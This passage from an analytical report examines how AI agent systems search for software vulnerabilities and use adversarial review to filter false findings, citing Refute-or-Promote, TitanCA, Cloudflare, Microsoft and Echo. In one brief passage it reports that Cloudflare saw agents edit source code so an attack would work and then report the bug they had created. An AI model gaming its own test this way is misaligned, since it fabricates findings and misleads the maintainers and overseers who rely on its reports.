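| Fixed in the project | 97 |
| Published as security advisories | 88 |

The outside firms judged 90.8 per cent of the candidates they reviewed to be real, though the 1,900 reviewed candidates may not be typical of the other 21,119. Only 6 per cent of the reported flaws had a fix, which Anthropic attributes to a shortage of people to do the checking. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that a finding reduces risk only when maintainers accept it, merge a fix and ship a release, and other projects adopt that release.

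Field reports usually lack a control group, which would be the same search run on the same code without the critics. They also can't measure recall, the share of all flaws that the search found, because the total number of flaws is unknown. The people running the search tend to change the procedure as they learn, so a late success may owe more to their experience than to the final design.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) partly addresses the problem of not knowing how many flaws a project contains. It tests search systems on specific versions of eight projects, using 95 CVEs credited to the systems of one company, AISLE. This makes it possible to measure a search system's recall, but only for flaws that AISLE's systems found.

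### How Refute-or-Promote works

False reports waste maintainers' time. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), the project behind the download tool curl closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent. The paper describes a 31-day search of seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard, using a procedure meant to stop false findings before anyone reports them. The final version of the procedure works as follows.

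1. **Search.** Several agents look for flaws in different parts of a program. Each gets different background material, such as past vulnerabilities or a list of recently edited code, and must explain why its own candidate might be harmless.
2. **First review.** One agent argues that the candidate is a real flaw. Two others try to disprove it, and they read only the claim, not the argument for it. The candidate survives if neither opponent finds a refutation in the code and the supporter has a plausible case.
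3. **Second review.** Two supporters face three opponents. One opponent reads all the analysis so far, another reads only the claim, and the third, which runs on a more capable model, reads a partial summary.
4. **Practical test.** An agent runs the software to see whether the flaw occurs. A security finding that has not passed a test may go on to the last critic, but not to the maintainers.
5. **Outside critic.** An agent from another model family reads a short summary and criticises the finding independently.

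An agent moves candidates from stage to stage, and a person reviews those that remain and can overrule a rejection. Unlike the debaters in most of the systems described so far, the supporters and opponents don't answer one another or try to agree. Hiding the supporter's argument should make it harder for a persuasive but wrong explanation to spread. The design includes an outside critic because Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same errors.

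### What the rejection rates show

The agents rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates, or 79 per cent. Agarwal used a nearly final version of the procedure on two targets, the colour-management library lcms2 and the cryptographic library wolfSSL, where the agents rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83 per cent.

The whole effort produced four CVEs, two in libfuse (a library for building file systems) and one each in lcms2 and OpenSSL. Maintainers also merged eight security-related fixes without a CVE. One of these was in OpenSSL, whose maintainers accepted it as a security fix although nobody had identified a way to trigger the flaw remotely. These 12 accepted results are about a third of the roughly 36 candidates that survived review, and some of the others were still awaiting a decision when the paper appeared. Outside the security search, the C++ standards body accepted one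 correction to its working draft and merged five editorial ones.

Agarwal paid about $250 for this on an ordinary subscription, or about $62 per CVE. These figures exclude Agarwal's time, which was probably the larger cost.

A high rejection rate alone is not evidence of good judgement, since a critic could reject 79 per cent of candidates at random. The rate also depends on the quality of the candidates. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that its system's initial rejection rate fell from 40 to 11 per cent. Cloudflare counts this as progress because its searching agents had better information and proposed fewer bad candidates.

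The figures for the individual stages are also approximate. Agarwal reports that the first review rejected about 63 per cent of candidates and the second about 42 per cent of the rest, which would leave about 37. The practical test and the outside critic could then have removed only about one more to reach the total of 36, yet the outside critic alone is credited with about five rejections. The mismatch may arise because Agarwal sorted the rejections into stages afterwards and some groups of candidates joined the count late. The stage figures can't show which stage was most useful.

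Results from libfuse also support using an outside critic. A Codex agent found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved, and three bugs they had missed. This suggests that mixing model families can help, but another review by a fresh Claude agent might also have found some of these mistakes and bugs.

### A flaw that did not exist

Agarwal's first search of OpenSSL used more than 80 agents. The agents concluded that the library's message-decryption code leaked enough information in its responses for an attacker to decrypt messages by repeated trial. All ten agents assigned to review the claim confirmed it, including an arbiter running on a more capable model. Elsewhere the paper says that all 80 or more agents endorsed the claim, but its detailed account mentions only the ten reviewers.

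Another agent, with no record of the discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Two different wrong keys gave identical results, so an attacker could not have told the keys apart. The reviewers had all assumed that correctly formatted data meant OpenSSL had recovered the right key, which is true only of the original message. Some reviewers had instructions to oppose the claim, but they had no reason to challenge an assumption they shared.

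After this failure, Agarwal made the practical test compulsory. The paper credits the improved procedure with the later OpenSSL CVE, which it says came from a second search that began on 29 March. However, OpenSSL's (2026) security advisory, published on 9 June, lists 18 March as the date Agarwal reported the flaw. If both dates are right, Agarwal reported the flaw before the second search began. This weakens the paper's comparison of OpenSSL results before and after the change.

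The same advisory lists a real weakness in the same part of the library, related to the one the agents had wrongly claimed. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it on 16 April. It arises under different conditions, and OpenSSL rated it low severity because the project knows of no application that would expose the weakness. The test had refuted the agents' claim as stated, but it could not rule out related weaknesses under conditions it did not try.

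### A real flaw that the agents rejected

The agents made the opposite mistake with lcms2. After four rounds, they unanimously rejected a possible arithmetic overflow, reasoning that triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Agarwal overruled them and asked another agent to look for a smaller input. It found one of only a few kilobytes.

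The flaw was real, and the Debian security tracker page *CVE-2026-41254* lists it as fixed in the Linux distribution's current releases, so the repair has reached users. It is also the only undisputed CVE from the two targets in the 30-candidate subset, since the status of the wolfSSL findings is disputed. Without the human decision, the version of the procedure that varied least would have produced no undisputed CVEs.

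Adding more opponents might not have helped, because the existing ones had checked a true statement about one large file and concluded too much from it. The new agent succeeded because it had a different question to answer.

In a third case, three agents reading the same specification made the same mistake about the byte order of a wolfSSL key, and a more capable model with a fresh context corrected it. Agarwal concludes that unanimity among agents should not by itself raise confidence in a finding. These cases show that unanimous agents can be badly wrong in either direction, but not how often, because the paper gives no count of unanimous verdicts that were right.

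Practical tests can also be wrong. One wolfSSL test detected the result of its own calculation and reported it as a leak from the library. Cloudflare saw agents edit the source code so that an attack would work, then report the bug they had created. Cloudflare's system now runs every test against an untouched copy of the code.

### How far the results generalise

Agarwal acknowledges the study's limits. One experienced person chose the targets, wrote the prompts, overruled rejections and added rules after failures. The first OpenSSL search led to 56 rules, about 30 of which carried over to wolfSSL. The procedure wasn't completely fixed even for the 30-candidate subset, because the faulty wolfSSL test led to another rule during that search.

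There was no ablation, so nobody knows whether the hidden arguments, the opponents or the outside critic helped. The choice of target may matter more than any of them, since about 15 agents found two CVEs in libfuse, while more than 80 found none in Chrome.

*OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that flagged 376 possible flaws, of which its adversarial reviewers rejected 186. Automated tests then confirmed 144 of the remaining 190, or 75.8 per cent. The paper presents this as independent support for the reviewers, but the tests didn't cover the 186 rejected findings. Testing those too need not take much extra work. It would be strong evidence that adversarial review works if almost none were confirmed, but if three quarters were, the review would have halved the list without improving it.

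*OpenAnt*'s tests also worked much better on some kinds of flaw than others. They confirmed every case of command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run unwanted commands, but flaws that depend on timing are hard to reproduce automatically. Discarding every suspected flaw without a working test will therefore miss some kinds of real flaw more often than others. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that running the software filters out false alarms effectively, but warns that a discarded suspected flaw could still be a critical vulnerability.

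### TitanCA and the mock court

VulTrial, the mock court of Widyasari and colleagues, has also been part of a much larger search. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this project by Singapore Management University and the Singaporean government's technology agency. By March 2026 the project had examined code from more than 127,000 public repositories. Developers had confirmed and fixed 203 of the flaws it found, and 118 had received CVEs.

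TitanCA checks code as developers submit it. For open-source projects, the work goes through three modules.

1. **Matcher.** A search program compares each function with known vulnerable ones, and a language model checks the closest matches. If it judges the function vulnerable, the function skips the other modules.
2. **Filter.** A single model trained to explain its reasoning examines the functions that remain. Those it considers safe leave the pipeline.
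3. **Mock court.** VulTrial hears the case against each function that is left and makes the final decision.

A CVE from TitanCA could therefore have come either from the matcher, without any debate, or from a function that the filter flagged and VulTrial confirmed as vulnerable. The article doesn't give separate counts for the two routes, so VulTrial's share of the 118 CVEs could be anything from none to all.

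Even on the second route, VulTrial can only keep or discard what the filter passes on. It can't recover flaws the filter missed, so its main possible benefit is fewer false alarms. The filter has a recall of about 77 per cent and a false positive rate of about 20 per cent. Given 100 vulnerable functions and 1,000 sound ones, it would pass on about 77 real flaws and 200 false alarms. Zhang, Li and colleagues give no figures for how VulTrial performs on such a list. VulTrial did only slightly better than chance on PrimeVul's pairs, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary code.

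The team first ran the filter and the mock court side by side, then put the filter first so that fewer functions needed several model calls. Their experience supports the point that filtering first can reduce cost, which is more modest than the article's claim that debate catches what single models miss. They also found that developers dismiss a correct warning if the explanation is wrong. Benchmarks that score only the label, as VulTrial's did, do not detect this problem.

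### Separate reviewers in company products

Anthropic released a security plugin for its coding tool Claude Code in July 2026. A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Один агент строит модель возможных атак, другой ищет уязвимости*, described it on 24 July. The plugin makes the independent re-checker available to ordinary developers.

Anthropic describes a full scan in which some Claude agents map the program and search for vulnerabilities. Separate verifier agents then analyse every finding before it can appear in the report. If the user asks for a repair, one agent writes it in a scratch copy of the code, and a second agent runs the project's tests where possible and reads the changes. The second agent has to confirm that the patch fixes the flaw, adds no new vulnerability and leaves the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. If it can't, the user gets a note explaining why instead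 of a patch. The user decides whether to apply a patch.

Anthropic's listing for the plugin, *Claude Security*, describes the patch reviewers as an adversarial panel and says ordinary code, not a model, counts the verification results. But the verifiers are Claude agents too, so they may share blind spots with the agents that proposed the findings. Anthropic's documentation describes no required practical test of the findings, like the one in Refute-or-Promote, and gives no accuracy figures.

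Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings, so it recommends scanning regularly. It also warns that a wrong statement in a user's notes can hide a vulnerability, and that the plugin is more likely to reject a real finding from another scanner if its description is only a few words long. Any procedure that shows reviewers only the claim carries the same risk. A short claim protects reviewers from a misleading argument, but it may leave out what they need to confirm the flaw.

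Cloudflare separates the two jobs further. It instructs its validator to disprove each finding and doesn't let it submit findings of its own. A second system, running on a different model, then checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in the company's real services. By June 2026 the searching agents had produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 passed validation. Findings from another search system were added to these, and the second system removed duplicates and minor issues, leaving 7,245 for engineers to act on. Cloudflare declines to claim a false-negative rate because, it says, nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code.

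Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to debate. More than 100 specialised agents examine the code, and agents called debaters argue for and against each finding before another stage tries to trigger the flaw. The system helped find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows. It also found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in an unpublished driver, with no false alarms, and detected 96 per cent of 28 past flaws in one Windows component.

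These are strong results for the whole system, and because the driver was unpublished, the system could not have memorised the answers. Microsoft argues that single-model systems would miss such bugs and that findings must survive cross-examination in the debate. But it publishes no results without the debaters, so readers cannot tell how much the debate added to the searching agents and the practical tests.

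### How little the models' findings overlap

Cloudflare and Agarwal both use different models to check one another. A study by Echo, a software supply chain company, suggests that different models are also useful for searching. In November, Mitchell reported in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (2026) that Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same code, search framework and validation process. The code came from three widely used open-source projects that Echo hasn't named. This is a vendor's study, and outsiders can't yet check the findings.

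The models produced 446 findings. Removing repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and code that an attacker couldn't reach left 121 potential issues.

| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| All three models | 1 |
| Two models | 20 |
| One model | 100 |

Echo concludes that the choice of model determines which flaws a team will see. That may be true, but Echo did not compare its results with three runs of the same model. Cloudflare found that a single run catches only about half the bugs that repeated runs do, so some of the difference between Echo's models could be variation between runs.

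A simple calculation shows how little is needed to produce the pattern. Suppose that there are N issues in the code and that each model finds each one with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then

issues found at least once = N × [1 − (1 − p)³], and total detections = 3Np.

Echo's models made 100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1 = 143 detections of 121 issues. This gives a detection probability p of about 0.16 and a total N of about 290 issues. With these values, the expected counts are about 100 issues found by one model, 20 by two and 1 by all three, which match Echo's results. The low overlap is consistent with each model finding about a sixth of the issues by chance.

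On these assumptions, all the models missed about 170 issues. The true number could well be higher, because some flaws are harder to find than others and models tend to miss the same ones. It could also be lower if some of the 100 findings that came from only one model are false alarms that passed validation.

A second comparison, SRLabs' test of four models on two codebases, also found little overlap. Only 2 of 53 vulnerability categories appeared in every model's findings. Those counts include unconfirmed findings, and one model examined only one of the codebases, which would reduce the overlap.

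If Echo had kept only the issues that at least two models found independently, it would have discarded 100 of the 121 issues. Agreement between searchers is therefore a poor test of whether a finding is real. Asking a second model to examine a specific finding is a different task, and Echo's results provide little evidence of how well models do it.

In these reports, models disagreed about severity. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour, not a flaw. After testing, Echo rated it low. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues high or critical, and automated tests confirmed 31 of those 55 as high severity. Agarwal's reviewers also lowered the severity score in eight of nine cases.
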